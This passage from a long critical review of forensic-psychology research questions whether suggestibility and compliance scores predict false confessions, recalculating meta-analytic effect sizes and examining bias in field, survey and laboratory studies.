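| 1990, other forensic cases | 204 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 1991, offender patients | 114 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 1991, resisters | 91 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 2.20 | 2.09 |
| 1991, matched resisters | 40 | 1.98 | 1.68 | 1.98 | 1.90 |
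| Icelandic prisoners | 271 (360 for compliance) | 0 | −0.09 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The printed value for the matched study is 1.98 for both traits, which doesn't match the recalculated figure for either. One may be a copying error. Otgaar and colleagues may also have used other statistics from the original papers for some entries. The errors are mostly small and go in both directions, but the two largest both exaggerate the effect of suggestibility.

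The choice of weights matters more than these errors. When each comparison is weighted by its number of people, the printed values for suggestibility average 0.64 and the recalculated ones 0.53. The published average of 1.09 is much higher, probably because a random-effects analysis assumes that the true effect differs from study to study and gives large and small studies nearly equal weight when results disagree this much. Applied to the printed values, this method produces an average a little over 1.0, with the 20 people in the 1984 study counting about half as much as the 271 Icelandic prisoners. Yet the 1984 result is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.4 to 3.9.

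The effect for compliance is more robust than the effect for suggestibility, averaging about 0.9 (weighted by the number of people) with either the printed or the recalculated values. Otgaar and colleagues conclude that suggestibility is linked to false confessions and compliance "to a lesser extent", but compliance had the larger effect in these field studies. Their ranking depends on laboratory experiments, in which only suggestibility had a statistically significant effect. The larger field effect for compliance is also harder to trust because the GCS is easy to fake.

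Otgaar and colleagues also report that heterogeneity (*I*²), the share of the variation between results beyond what chance would produce, was about 99% for both traits. The usual formula, applied to the figures in their table, gives about 90% for suggestibility, but either number means that chance explains little of the variation. The results differ because the studies used different comparison groups. For suggestibility, the three comparisons with resisters have an average *d* of 1.92, and the other three average 0.32. An average of all six therefore depends mainly on how many studies happened to use resisters.

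The 1990 study, with 204 people and an ordinary comparison group, is a better guide than the pooled figure. Its *d* of 0.47 means a randomly chosen alleged false confessor would outscore a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 63 times in 100. With a *d* of 1.09, the figure would be 78 times in 100.

### Repeated use of the same people

The pooled analysis includes the 76 alleged false confessors from 1991 in two comparisons, one with the patients and one with the resisters. It treats the two results as independent, although an unusually high average among the 76 would inflate both.

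There may be more overlap between the studies. Gudjonsson (2018) reports in *The Psychology of False Confessions* that he had worked on only 16 disputed-confession cases up to 1986. Referrals from solicitors increased rapidly after new rules on police questioning came into force in England and Wales in January 1986. By the end of 2016 he had accepted 486 cases involving 504 people, an average of about 16 new people a year over the previous 30 years.

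The four studies contain 208 alleged false confessors. If they were all different people from Gudjonsson's own casework, he would have had to assess nearly 40 a year between 1987 and 1991, more than twice his long-run average. He may have had a few exceptionally busy years, or colleagues may have supplied some cases, but it seems more likely that many of the same people appear in the 1990 study and both 1991 studies. The three samples have similar average scores and ages, which is consistent with overlap but doesn't prove it.

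If so, the four studies are closer to one collection of cases than to four separate confirmations of the finding, and the psychologist who designed the tests compared that collection with several different groups.

### How a confession can be proved false

Kassin and colleagues list four ways to prove that a confession is false, which come from a study of 125 proven cases in the United States by Steven Drizin and Richard Leo:

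- It turns out that no crime took place.
- The person could not physically have committed the crime, for example because they were somewhere else.
- The police catch the real offender, who has no connection with the person who confessed.
- Scientific tests, such as DNA tests, show that the person who confessed is innocent.

In 1975, as a young detective in Reykjavík, Gudjonsson came across the simplest kind of proof that a confession is false. A woman reported that a man she had met the night before had stolen her purse. The man had been drinking heavily and was prone to blackouts. He could not remember taking the purse but accepted that he must have done so and apologised. The woman then found the purse, with nothing missing.

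Most disputed confessions are never proved false. The review *False Confessions* explains that false confessions are hard to study because no organisation keeps a list of them from which to draw a random sample, researchers often cannot obtain the police reports and recordings, and even a full file may leave some doubt about what happened. DNA testing was also of little help to the early studies, since the first DNA exoneration in the United States came only in 1989.

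Retraction proves none of the four things on the list. Otgaar and colleagues acknowledge that the truth of the confessions in the field studies is unknown, but in the summary of their review they say they "unequivocally" found a link with false confessions. *The Link between False Confessions, Suggestibility, and Compliance* (Otgaar, Schell-Leugers and colleagues, 2025), their later briefing for police officers, omits the warning that the truth of the confessions is unknown. It describes the people in the studies as having "indicated" that they confessed falsely, but reports the results as a difference between false confessors and people who did not falsely confess.

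### What guilty retractors would do to the result

Some people who retract a confession are guilty, and their presence in the "false" group could distort *d* in either direction. Suppose that half of the 100 people in the 1990 study were guilty. The average for the whole group was 11.4, so

11.4 = 0.5 × (innocent average) + 0.5 × (guilty average).

Many pairs of averages satisfy this equation. The table shows three of them, using the pooled standard deviation of 5.51 throughout for simplicity.

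| Guilty retractors' average | Innocent retractors' average | *d*, innocent retractors against other forensic cases | *d*, innocent against guilty retractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 | 14.0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 11.4 | 11.4 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 13.4 | 9.4 | 0.11 | −0.73 |

In the first row, guilty retractors score the same as other forensic cases. This could happen if guilty people retract on a lawyer's advice, whatever their personality. Including them dilutes the effect, so the true *d* is twice the 0.47 calculated from the group averages. If a share *g* of the group is guilty and scores like the comparison group, the observed *d* is (1 − *g*) times the true one.

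The second row would apply if suggestible people are more likely to confess under pressure, whether or not they are guilty, and to retract the confession once the pressure ends. Scores would then not help identify which retracted confessions are false. In the third row, guilty retractors have the higher scores, perhaps because some of them exaggerate their suggestibility when tested, so a high score would be slight evidence of guilt.

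The last column is the most relevant to a court deciding whether a particular retracted confession is true. Its values range from 0.94 to −0.73, and the published averages for the 1990 study fit all three rows equally well. The first row seems the most plausible to anyone who accepts the Gudjonsson and Clark model, but that judgment rests on the model rather than the data.

The comparison group could contain similar errors. Some of the people in the 104 other forensic cases may have confessed falsely and never retracted. If they scored high, they would narrow the gap between the two groups.

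### Who gets tested

The alleged false confessors were not a random sample of people who retract confessions. Gudjonsson explains that until the mid-1980s many of his cases came from psychiatrists whom lawyers had instructed, and that later most came directly from solicitors. Solicitors may have referred mainly the clients who seemed easily led.

This kind of selection could create much of the observed difference by itself. Suppose that suggestibility has nothing to do with false confessions, and that people who retract have an average Total of 8.5 with a standard deviation of 4.3, like the original GSS 1 sample. Suppose also that a solicitor's impression of how easily led a client is correlates at 0.5 with the client's score. If solicitors refer only the fifth of their clients who seem most easily led, those clients will be about 1.4 standard deviations above average on the solicitor's impression.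 Their expected average on the test is then

8.5 + 0.5 × 1.4 × 4.3 ≈ 11.5.

The actual average in the 1990 study was 11.4. If solicitors in the example referred half of their clients rather than a fifth, the average would be about 10.2. Nobody knows how selective the solicitors were, and the example shows only that selective referral could produce an average of about this size even if suggestibility had no link with false confessions.

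The comparison with other forensic cases partly addresses this problem, because those people had also been referred for assessment. But someone referred for a possible mental illness, for example, may not have seemed easily led. A fairer comparison group would be people whose solicitors suspected they were suggestible but who had not retracted a confession.

An expert instructed in a disputed-confession case also usually knows why the person is being tested, which could affect how firmly the expert delivers the criticism between the two rounds of questions. In Bain's experiment with adults, an abrupt manner raised the average Total by 2.3 points, almost as much as the 2.6-point gap in the 1990 study. There is no evidence that Gudjonsson treated the groups differently, but a study in which the examiner did not know who had retracted a confession would rule out this explanation.

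### The appeals as evidence

British courts quashed convictions in 34 cases between 1989 and 2009. These cases seem to offer stronger evidence because an appeal court has examined each one. Gudjonsson counts 27 murder cases and 4 terrorism cases, and 46 successful appellants across all 34.

His appendix lists the vulnerabilities that experts identified in each of the 34 cases. They found suggestibility in 13, compliance in 14, and at least one of the two in 19. Borderline IQ, personality disorder and a habit of lying also appear repeatedly, often in the same people, so the cases cannot show how much suggestibility contributed by itself.

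Later summaries make the link look somewhat stronger. Kassin and colleagues count 24 cases in which vulnerability was the main issue, while Gudjonsson counts 23. They seem to have added Stephen Miller's case, in which the police questioning was also oppressive. They report that high suggestibility or compliance was the most prominent risk factor in 19 of the 24, but their percentage, 82.6%, is 19 out of 23. Gudjonsson also classifies three of the 19 cases in his appendix mainly under police or procedural impropriety: Miller's, the Darvell brothers', and that of Robert Hindes and Hugh Hanna. Without these, 16 of his 23 vulnerability cases, or about 70%, involved either trait.

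A more serious problem with using these cases to validate the tests is that courts relied on the test results in deciding some of them. Experts found Donald Pendleton, for example, suggestible, compliant and acquiescent. The Court of Appeal heard their evidence but dismissed his appeal. In 2001 the House of Lords quashed his conviction, largely because of that evidence, and his case became one of the 34 in which a vulnerable person's conviction rested on an unreliable confession. Engin Raghip's appeal also depended on his GSS scores, and Gudjonsson credits the test with helping to overturn wrongful convictions.

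Quashed convictions are partly circular evidence that high scorers confess falsely. A high score makes a court more willing to quash a conviction, which then counts as another false confession by a high scorer. An innocent person with an average score is less likely to win an appeal and so to be counted. Psychologists or psychiatrists testified in 15 of the 34 cases, and Gudjonsson testified in 11 of those.

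The courts may still have been right, since some of the appellants had strong evidence that did not depend on any scale. David MacKenzie, whose conviction for killing two elderly women was quashed in 1992, had also confessed to crimes he could not have committed, including a murder that an examiner had invented to test him. Evidence like this shows directly that a person will confess to things they have not done. But an appeal court decides whether a conviction is safe, not whether the appellant is innocent.

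One way to avoid this circularity is to use only cases in which something other than a psychological assessment established innocence. Gudjonsson mentions DNA evidence in three of the 34 cases. It cleared Robert Hodgson, and in the cases of Stefan Kiszko and Stephen Miller it led to the conviction of the real murderers. Of the three, only Miller has suggestibility or compliance listed in the appendix. Hodgson is listed with a severe personality disorder and pathological lying, and Kiszko with no vulnerability, because his appeal was based on evidence that the prosecution had suppressed. Little of the evidence from the appeals is independent of the tests, and three cases are far too few to estimate a rate. A high score might also have been reported for Kiszko if his appeal had depended on one.

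### The missing comparison

None of Gudjonsson's four studies compares people who retracted a confession with people who maintained one. That comparison would be the most informative one possible without proving who was innocent. Everyone in both groups would have confessed, so a difference in scores could not simply reflect the difference between people who confess and people who don't.

The average Total of people who maintained their confessions could change the meaning of the earlier findings. If it was 11, the 2.6-point gap in the 1990 study would shrink to 0.4 points, or a *d* of about 0.07, and the high scores of alleged false confessors would be typical of people who confess. If it was 8.8, like that of the other forensic cases, the gap would stay at 2.6 points and the case for the GSS would be considerably stronger. Some of those 104 people may have maintained their confessions,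 but the published averages do not separate them from the rest.

Even this comparison would have limits, because some guilty people retract their confessions and some innocent people never do. A better study would compare confessions proved false in one of the four ways with confessions confirmed by independent evidence, such as a weapon that the police didn't know about until the suspect led them to it.

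## Scores of prisoners and students who say they once confessed falsely

A fairer test is to give the scales to everyone in a prison or college who agrees to take part, ask whether they have ever confessed falsely, and compare the scores of those who say yes with the scores of the rest. Solicitors haven't selected these people for seeming easily led, and a high score in a research study won't help anyone win an appeal.

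The weakness of these studies is that they rely on people's own word to decide who confessed falsely. The confession may be years old, and researchers usually don't check the case file. A guilty prisoner who has told his family that the police forced him to confess may well tell a researcher the same. Missing real false confessions does more harm to a test of suggestibility. An innocent person who came to believe they were guilty, and still does, will say they never confessed falsely, even though suggestibility should matter most in this kind of false confession.

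### Icelandic prisoners

Gudjonsson and the psychologist Jon Fridrik Sigurdsson studied prison inmates in Iceland. In *The psychological characteristics of 'false confessors'* (1996), they report that 62 inmates, or 12%, said they had made a false confession during a police interview. They compared these 62 with other inmates on the GSS 1, the GCS, an intelligence test and several personality questionnaires. The means and standard deviations below come from Otgaar and colleagues, and the effect sizes and intervals are calculated from them.

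| Scale | Prisoners reporting a false confession | Other prisoners | Difference | Cohen's *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Suggestibility | 9.0 (SD 4.8), 58 people | 9.4 (SD 4.5), 213 people | −0.4 | −0.09 (−0.38 to 0.20) |
| Compliance (GCS) | 10.6 (SD 3.1), 62 people | 9.4 (SD 3.4), 298 people | 1.2 | 0.36 (0.08 to 0.63) |

The prisoners who reported a false confession were no more suggestible than the others, and the sample was large enough for this to count as evidence. The interval's upper limit is 0.20, well below the 0.47 from Gudjonsson's 1990 study of people who had retracted confessions. The two groups of prisoners differed modestly in compliance.

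The 62 also scored much lower for compliance than the retractors Gudjonsson had assessed. They averaged 10.6 on the GCS, while the retractors in the 1990 study averaged 14.8 and that study's comparison group averaged 10.8. Part of the 4.2-point gap may exist because Icelanders score lower on the questionnaire. The other Icelandic prisoners averaged 9.4, which is 1.4 points below the 1990 comparison group, and a national difference of that size would explain about a third of the gap. The rest could come from how solicitors chose clients for assessment, the retractors' motive to look compliant, or a real difference between the false confessions in the two samples.

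Besides being more compliant, the 62 were more antisocial and more emotionally changeable than the other inmates. Sigurdsson and Gudjonsson concluded that false confession in Iceland may be largely confined to persistent offenders with antisocial traits. This doesn't fit the usual picture of a false confessor as a timid person whom detectives overwhelm.

The 62 also scored lower on two deception questionnaires, which measure how far people deny unflattering things to themselves and to others. This suggests another explanation for the compliance result. People who readily admit to failings may mark more of the compliant statements as true and be more willing to mention a false confession. But the available evidence counts against this. Among 237 Icelandic inmates, neither deception score correlated significantly with suggestibility or compliance, according to *The relationship of suggestibility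 and compliance with self-deception and other-deception*.

### Prisoners who came to believe their confessions

Among the 62, the prisoners whose false confessions Sigurdsson and Gudjonsson classed as internalized did have raised suggestibility scores, as the theory predicts for this type of confession. They also confabulated more on the GSS 1, meaning that they distorted or invented more details when they recalled the story.

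If a few prisoners scored high and the whole group averaged only 9.0, the rest must have scored lower. Suppose that 6 of the 58 with GSS scores had internalized their confessions and that they averaged 14. The other 52 would then have averaged

(58 × 9.0 − 6 × 14) / 52 ≈ 8.4,

a full point below the prisoners who reported no false confession. In this sample, then, a high GSS score had no visible connection with false confessions that the person never believed. An expert who wants to cite a high score therefore needs to know which type of confession the defendant claims to have made. If the defendant says, "I knew I hadn't done it, but I wanted to go home", these results give the score little weight.

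The subgroup result also needs some caution. Whether a confession counts as internalized depends on what the prisoner remembers believing during an interrogation that may have happened years earlier. People who confabulate about a short story may also confabulate about what they believed then. Dividing a group into types also gives a researcher several chances to find a difference in one of them, although in this case there was already a theoretical reason to expect a difference in this type.

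Another analysis by Sigurdsson and Gudjonsson removes personality from the comparison by looking at two confessions from the same person. According to *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent* (Volbert, May and colleagues, 2019), they studied 51 Icelandic inmates who said they had once confessed falsely, and compared that confession with the true one each had made to his current offence. The inmates recalled more external pressure, such as from the police, for the false confession. For the true one, they recalled more internal pressure, such as guilt, and a stronger belief that the police could prove the case.

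All 51 men had made at least one true confession and, if they are to be believed, at least one false one. Since the same man made both, a stable trait cannot explain the difference between the two. This also limits the use of either scale in court, because a man's GSS or GCS score is the same for both confessions and so cannot show which one is false.

### Students who confessed and students who denied

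A survey of students came closer than Gudjonsson's studies of retractors to comparing people who disowned a confession with people who stood by one. Gudjonsson, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2004), in *Confessions and Denials and the Relationship with Personality*, questioned 1,080 students at 10 Icelandic colleges and sorted their accounts into true confessions, false confessions, true denials and false denials. These groups allow comparisons between true and false confessors, and between innocent people who confessed and those who denied guilt.

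The students filled in the GCS and several questionnaires on personality and delinquency. The GSS, which takes an examiner about an hour per person, was not among the listed measures. The researchers expected the false confessors to have more disordered personalities and longer histories of offending than the true confessors or the true deniers. They found that false confessions were more likely among students who had offended more and whom the police had interrogated more often. They also linked false confession to antisocial traits, but compliance does not appear among their main findings.

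The survey could easily have missed a link with compliance. A quarter of the students, about 270, had been interrogated by police, and 3.7% of these, about 10 people, said they had confessed falsely. With 10 people in one group and 260 in the other, the 95% margin of error for *d* is about ±0.63. If the true effect were 0.36, as among the Icelandic prisoners, a survey of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five.

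False denials by guilty students were associated with antisocial traits, just as false confessions were. Denying a true accusation is the opposite of giving way to the police, so a general readiness to give way can't explain both. A readiness to lie to the police could explain both, and so could a long history of dealings with them.

A follow-up survey of 666 Icelandic university students fits this reading. In *The role of personality in relation to confessions and denials*, Gudjonsson, Sigurdsson and Einarsson (2004) asked the students about false admissions to teachers and parents. The best predictors were antisocial traits, impulsivity, and the extent and seriousness of the students' delinquency. A teacher has far less power than a detective, and a pupil may well take the blame for a friend.

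### Compliance and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder

Later research shifted towards attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Gudjonsson, Sigurdsson and three colleagues gave the GSS and the GCS to 90 male prisoners within 10 days of their admission and screened them for ADHD symptoms. Symptoms were associated with compliance but not with suggestibility, and prisoners with symptoms were more likely to report a false confession (King's College London, *Relationship between compliance, false suggestion and ADHD amongst prisoners*, 2008). The link with compliance was stronger for current symptoms than for childhood ones (Frances, *Interrogative suggestibility, compliance and false confessions among prisoners*, 2009).

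It is tempting to conclude that ADHD makes people compliant and that compliance makes them confess. The results are consistent with that chain but don't establish it, because two things can each be related to a third without being related to each other. Suppose that ADHD symptoms correlated at 0.4 with compliance and at 0.4 with reported false confession. The correlation between compliance and false confession could then lie anywhere from

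0.4 × 0.4 − (1 − 0.4²) = −0.68

to a perfect 1. What a court would want to know is how the GCS scores of prisoners who reported a false confession compared with those of the others, and the associations with ADHD cannot answer that.

Gudjonsson, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2010), in *Inattention, hyperactivity/impulsivity and antisocial personality disorder*, describe what appears to be the same group of 90 prisoners. The 22 who reported a false confession had more symptoms of inattention (*d* = 1.03) and hyperactivity (*d* = 0.58) than the other prisoners. When the researchers put antisocial personality disorder, hyperactivity and inattention into one statistical model, only inattention still predicted false confession. The effect of inattention was nearly three times as large as that of compliance among the earlier Icelandic prisoners, although an estimate from 22 people is imprecise.

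Suspects who cannot concentrate may lose track of long questions or agree to things to get out of the room. They could do either without being suggestible in the sense that the GSS measures, so a psychologist who tested them only with the GSS could report an average score and miss the relevant weakness.

Research on Icelandic students has also shifted toward other factors. A 2006 survey of 804 college students still included the GCS, but it mainly examined how the students' parents had treated them (King's College London, *Relationship between false confessions and perceptions of parental rearing practices*, 2006). Much larger national surveys looked at a broad range of psychological and criminological factors. One, by Gudjonsson, Sigurdsson and colleagues, covered 10,472 students (*Custodial interrogation, false confession and individual differences*, 2006). In another, of 11,388 young people,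 hyperactivity predicted reported false confessions across all age groups (*A national study into temperament as a critical susceptibility factor*).

### Confessing to protect someone else

Many people who say they confessed falsely did so for reasons largely unrelated to giving in to questioning. Allison Redlich, Richard Kulish and Henry Steadman interviewed 65 US jail inmates with serious mental illness, 30 of whom described a true confession and 35 a false one. Marquette University Law School's *Why Confess?* (2011) reports that, when asked to explain in their own words why they had confessed, the true confessors most often mentioned guilt or honesty, while the false confessors most often said they had wanted to protect somebody.

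Everyone in the study had confessed, so Redlich and colleagues had the right groups for a direct test of the scales. Their reported results cover motives and pressure, but not GSS or GCS scores. The results do suggest why guilty people who confess need not be unusually suggestible. On a scale from 1 to 7, the true confessors gave their highest rating, 5.59, to seeing no point in denying the offence.

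Few inmates mentioned police bullying when they answered in their own words, but when asked to rate it as a reason, they gave it an average of 4.21 out of 7. According to Volbert and colleagues, the false confessors reported significantly more external pressure than the true confessors. A person can want to shield a brother and also fear the detective, so the apparent share of protective confessions depends partly on how researchers ask.

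Volbert and colleagues read out a list of possible reasons for confessing falsely to patients in six German forensic hospitals, which hold offenders whom courts have ordered into secure treatment. Of the 24 patients who reported a false confession, 15 (63%) said they had been protecting the real offender, and they gave hardly any other reason. The other nine gave reasons such as pressure in the interview, exhaustion and hope of release from custody. The researchers used no personality scales, but this split affects how to interpret studies that did, because it suggests that "false confessors" are two groups with different motives.

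If the Icelandic prisoners divided in the same way, the confessions made to protect someone could have hidden a moderate effect of suggestibility. Suppose 63% of the alleged false confessors were protecting someone and were no more suggestible than other prisoners. The *d* for the whole group would then be 0.37 times the *d* for those who confessed for other reasons. Since the 95% interval for the whole group reaches 0.20, the *d* among those others could be as high as about 0.54. The Icelandic result therefore rules out a large effect for false confessions in general, but a medium effect is still possible for false confessions made under pressure.

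The same reasoning is inconclusive for compliance. If people who protect others are no more compliant than average, the observed *d* of 0.36 implies a *d* of nearly 1 among those who gave in to pressure, which would be a large effect. But a high GCS score may also reflect a readiness to give way to friends. Compliant prisoners may therefore have confessed mainly because their friends expected them to take the blame, in which case we can infer little from their scores about how they respond to detectives.

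Protective confessions may also help explain why prisoners and retractors gave such different results. These confessions seldom appear among exonerations, and *European exonerations* suggests several reasons: the authorities often discover the truth before a conviction, the penalty may be too mild for the person to bother correcting the record, or the person may still want to protect the offender. People who confess to protect someone have little reason to retract or to hire a psychologist, so a disputed confession in court is more likely to have been made under pressure. Gudjonsson's retractors are a closer match for such cases than the prisoners are, despite the way solicitors chose them.

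### More interviews, more chances to confess

The more often the police question someone, the more chances that person has to confess falsely. Suppose that every innocent suspect has a 10% chance of confessing in each interview, whatever their personality. Their chance of confessing falsely at least once is 19% over two interviews and 65% over ten. Any trait that brings people into frequent contact with the police will then be more common among false confessors, even if it has no effect on whether they confess in a given interview.

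Antisocial personality is the obvious example. Sigurdsson and Gudjonsson also questioned 108 juvenile offenders, none of whom reported a false confession. At the adult prisoners' rate, about 13 would have. Young people are normally more vulnerable in police interviews, so the lack of reports fits better with the idea that false confessions accumulate over a long criminal career.

Compliance could produce the same pattern less directly. A compliant young man who goes along with his friends' burglaries will meet the police more often than one who refuses. He may therefore have both a false confession and a high GCS score, even if he resists detectives as well as anyone else.

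This explanation accounts less well for the link between ADHD and false confessions. *A national epidemiological study investigating risk factors for police interrogation* compares young Icelanders by ADHD symptoms and medication. Police had interrogated 12.4% of those with neither symptoms nor medication, and 48.5% of those who still had symptoms despite taking medication. Among those interrogated at least once, 10.8% of the first group and 40.2% of the second reported a false confession. Some of that difference may still reflect how many times each person was interrogated.

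The opportunity to confess falsely also affects the comparison group. Of the 153 German patients, 58 said that the police had never interviewed them about an offence they had not committed. Most surveys would count these 58 as people who had never confessed falsely, along with the 71 who had been interviewed about such an offence and had not confessed. If the 58 were typical of the patients as a whole, including them would shrink a difference in average scores by only about 11%. This mixing could not by itself have hidden a large effect of suggestibility among the Icelandic prisoners.

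The number of wrongful interviews is a bigger problem, since it ranged from 1 to 50 among the other 95 patients. A better study would ask people how often the police had questioned them while they were innocent, then compare the GSS and GCS scores of those who confessed with the scores of those who were questioned equally often while innocent but did not confess.

### Scores collected years later

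All these studies measure traits after the confession. Testing prisoners within 10 days of admission limits the effect of the current sentence on their scores, but not the effect of earlier sentences or of the false confession. The stress of the first days in prison may also alter the scores.

The GCS is more exposed to this problem than the GSS because it asks people to describe themselves. Someone who remembers giving in to two detectives at 19 has a good reason to mark "I give in easily to people when I am pressured" as true. The false confession would then have raised the score, and the higher score would not be evidence that compliance led to the confession. A small effect of this kind would be enough to produce the result from the Icelandic prison, where the two groups differed by 1.2 points, or about one statement out of 20.

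## Police-station and laboratory tests of prediction

Researchers can avoid the problems of late testing by giving people the tests first and then seeing who confesses. One team did this with real suspects, although nobody could be sure which were innocent. Several others have done it with students in laboratories, where everyone was innocent but confessing had only minor consequences.

### Suspects tested before their police interviews

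Pearse and colleagues (1998), in *Police Interviewing and Psychological Vulnerabilities*, expected psychologically vulnerable suspects to be particularly likely to confess. They had 160 suspects at two London police stations psychologically assessed before the police interviewed them. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while the others stay the same. The analysis included the assessment results, the interview procedure and the suspects' backgrounds.

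Vulnerability did not predict who confessed. Suspects were more likely to confess if they were young or had taken an illicit drug in the previous 24 hours. They were less likely to confess if a legal adviser was present at the interview or if they had previously been in prison or on remand. The link with legal advisers is hard to interpret. Solicitors often advise silence, but suspects who intend to deny an offence may also be keener to have a solicitor.

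This result covers all confessions, most of which are presumably true. Suppose 80 of the 160 suspects confessed and 4 of those confessions were false. Even if the four innocent confessors scored one standard deviation above everyone else, they would raise the average for all 80 by only 0.05 standard deviations. With two groups of 80, the margin of error is about 0.31 standard deviations. The study could therefore have found a moderate link between vulnerability and confessing, but it had almost no chance of finding a link with false confessions.

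Routine police interviews in England at that time were also mostly short and mild, unlike the almost 13 hours of questioning that led to Stephen Miller's false confession. A test of how people respond to pressure may predict little in such interviews, because the police applied hardly any.

Pearse and colleagues did not find more vulnerability among suspects who confessed than among those who did not confess. This is some evidence, at least for routine interviews, that the high GSS scores of people who retracted their confessions are not simply typical of everyone who confesses, guilty or innocent. The retractors' scores could still reflect false confessions made under pressure, or the way solicitors chose clients for assessment.

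### The computer-crash experiment

Researchers can be certain that a confession is false if they accuse people of something that never happened. Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel published the standard method in 1996. A student sits at a computer for what seems to be a reaction-time test and types letters that another person reads aloud. The experimenter has warned the student not to touch the ALT key, saying this would crash the program and destroy the data. After about a minute the computer crashes, as planned, and the experimenter accuses the student of hitting the key.

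The experimenter then asks the student to sign a statement: "I hit the ALT-key and caused the program to crash. Data were lost." A signature counts as a compliant false confession. Outside the room, an assistant who seems unconnected with the experiment asks the student what happened. A student who accepts the blame in this conversation has internalized the confession, and one who invents details of how it happened has confabulated.

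The computer records every key press, so the experimenters know that none of the students touched the forbidden key. No study of suspects or prisoners establishes innocence with nearly as much certainty.

Kassin and Kiechel varied the typing speed and whether a supposed witness claimed to have seen the student hit the key. The table gives the percentages for their 75 students.

| Response | Slow typing, no witness | Fast typing, no witness | Slow typing, witness | Fast typing, witness |
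|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 35 | 65 | 89 | 100 |
| Internalized | 0 | 12 | 44 | 65 |
| Confabulated | 0 | 0 | 6 | 35 |

Everyone who typed fast and faced a witness signed the confession, so no personality test could have distinguished those who signed from those who refused. Experiments on individual differences need enough people in both groups, and in several later experiments very few people refused.

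### Which students signed?

*Individual differences and false confessions* (Horselenberg, Merckelbach and Josephs, 2003) reports the experiment that best fits the definition of predictive validity, though it is one of the smallest. The 34 participants, all female psychology students, had taken the GSS 1 and the GCS about eight months before they were accused of pressing the forbidden key, this time SHIFT. The experimenter claimed to have seen the student press it and said that signing a confession would cut her payment from $10 to $2. Even so, 27 students signed.

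Complete scores were available for 21 students who signed and 6 who refused. The signers averaged 9.7 for Total Suggestibility and the refusers 8.5 (*d* = 0.35), but with only six refusers the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.3. On the GCS the refusers scored slightly higher, 10.7 against 9.7. Horselenberg and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence that personality mattered, but they could have missed even a large effect. The eight-month gap is unlikely to explain the result, since they cite correlations of 0.83 for the GSS and 0.88 for the GCS when people retake the tests after a long interval.

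Horselenberg, Merckelbach and colleagues (2006), in *False confessions in the lab*, ran three more experiments. In a computer-crash experiment, 38 of 56 students signed a confession. In the other two, with 9 and 12 participants, only one person confessed each time. Of the five traits they measured, only fantasy proneness, a tendency towards vivid and frequent daydreaming, was associated with false confession.

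Otgaar and colleagues divided the 56 students into two groups by whether the experimenters had accused them of hitting the F12 key or the Windows key. For suggestibility, *d* was −0.25 in one group and 0.71 in the other. The 0.71 seems to depend on two people who refused to sign. Otgaar and colleagues report that the refusers in that group averaged 3.5 (SD 4.9) on the GSS and 7.5 (SD 0.7) on the GCS. Scores of 0 and 7 on the GSS, and 7 and 8 on the GCS, would produce exactly these figures.

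Forrest, Wadkins and Larson (2006), in *Suspect personality, police interrogations, and false confessions*, tested 98 people, 80 of whom signed a confession. They reported that none of the personality variables was related to confessing. Yet Otgaar and colleagues list an average Yield of 4.96 for those who signed and 3.49 for those who refused. This is a medium effect (*d* of about 0.5), and its 95% interval only just includes zero. With more than 18 refusers, the same difference could easily have been statistically significant.

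The best laboratory evidence that compliance predicts false confessions comes from Blair's 2004 dissertation, *The Roles of Interrogation, Perception, and Personality in Producing Compliant False Confessions*. Blair tested a different explanation, that these confessions result from police tactics and how suspects see their situation. The results did not support that theory, and Blair concluded that personality might play a large role. Otgaar and colleagues calculate a *d* of 0.48 for compliance from the version published in 2007, which covered 196 students.

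The largest experiment, reported by Klaver, Lee and Rose (2008) in *Effects of personality, interrogation techniques and plausibility in an experimental false confession paradigm*, had 219 students, of whom 43% confessed and 10% internalized the confession. Students with higher Shift scores were more likely to confess. Compliance had the most influence on men and on Asian students. The British Psychological Society's summary, *The type of interrogation likely to lead to false confessions* (Jarrett, 2008), adds that self-esteem made no difference.

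Shift is a plausible predictor here because an experimenter tells people they have made a mistake both in the computer-crash experiment and between the two rounds of the GSS. But Shift is the less reliable of the two GSS part-scores, so other researchers would need to repeat the finding before an expert could rely on it.

### The average effect, recalculated

Otgaar and colleagues combined these experiments and reported an average *d* of 0.33 for suggestibility and 0.12 for compliance. Only the suggestibility effect was statistically significant. The table lists the values they used, their averages and a recalculation.

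| Experiment | People | Suggestibility, *d* | Compliance, *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horselenberg and colleagues (2003) | 34 | 0.35 | −0.28 |
| Horselenberg and colleagues (2006), one key | 56 in both groups | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Horselenberg and colleagues (2006), other key | – | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Forrest and colleagues | 98 | 0.52 (Yield) | – |
| Blair, 2007 version | 196 | – | 0.48 |
| Klaver and colleagues | 219 | 0.19 (Yield) | 0.11 |
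| Published average (95% interval) | – | 0.33 (0.10 to 0.55) | 0.12 (−0.18 to 0.43) |
| Recalculated average (95% interval) | – | 0.22 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.25 (0.06 to 0.44) |

The recalculation weights each result by its precision, which depends heavily on the size of the smaller group. This gives an average of 0.25 for compliance, twice the published figure. Without Blair's result the average is 0.12, so Otgaar and colleagues may have omitted that result by mistake. Weighting by the number of people instead puts both averages a little under 0.3.

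Otgaar and colleagues relied on these laboratory averages to rank suggestibility above compliance. If the two effects are about equal, that ranking has little support. But the figures for Blair's and Klaver's experiments are less certain than the others because Otgaar and colleagues had to estimate them from odds ratios.

The average for suggestibility also leaves out Klaver and colleagues' main finding, which was an association with Shift. For that experiment, Otgaar and colleagues used Yield, which had an effect of only 0.19.

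Two experiments are missing from the average because the necessary figures were not available. Redlich and Goodman (2003) tested 96 people aged 12 to 26 and found a link between suggestibility and false confession. Newring and O'Donohue (2008), in *False Confessions and Influenced Witnesses*, gave the GSS 1 to students just before a staged crash. Of the 26 students treated as suspects, 12 confessed, and their personalities did not differ reliably from those of the students who didn't. Including these experiments could move the average in either direction.

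### Students who believed they had done it

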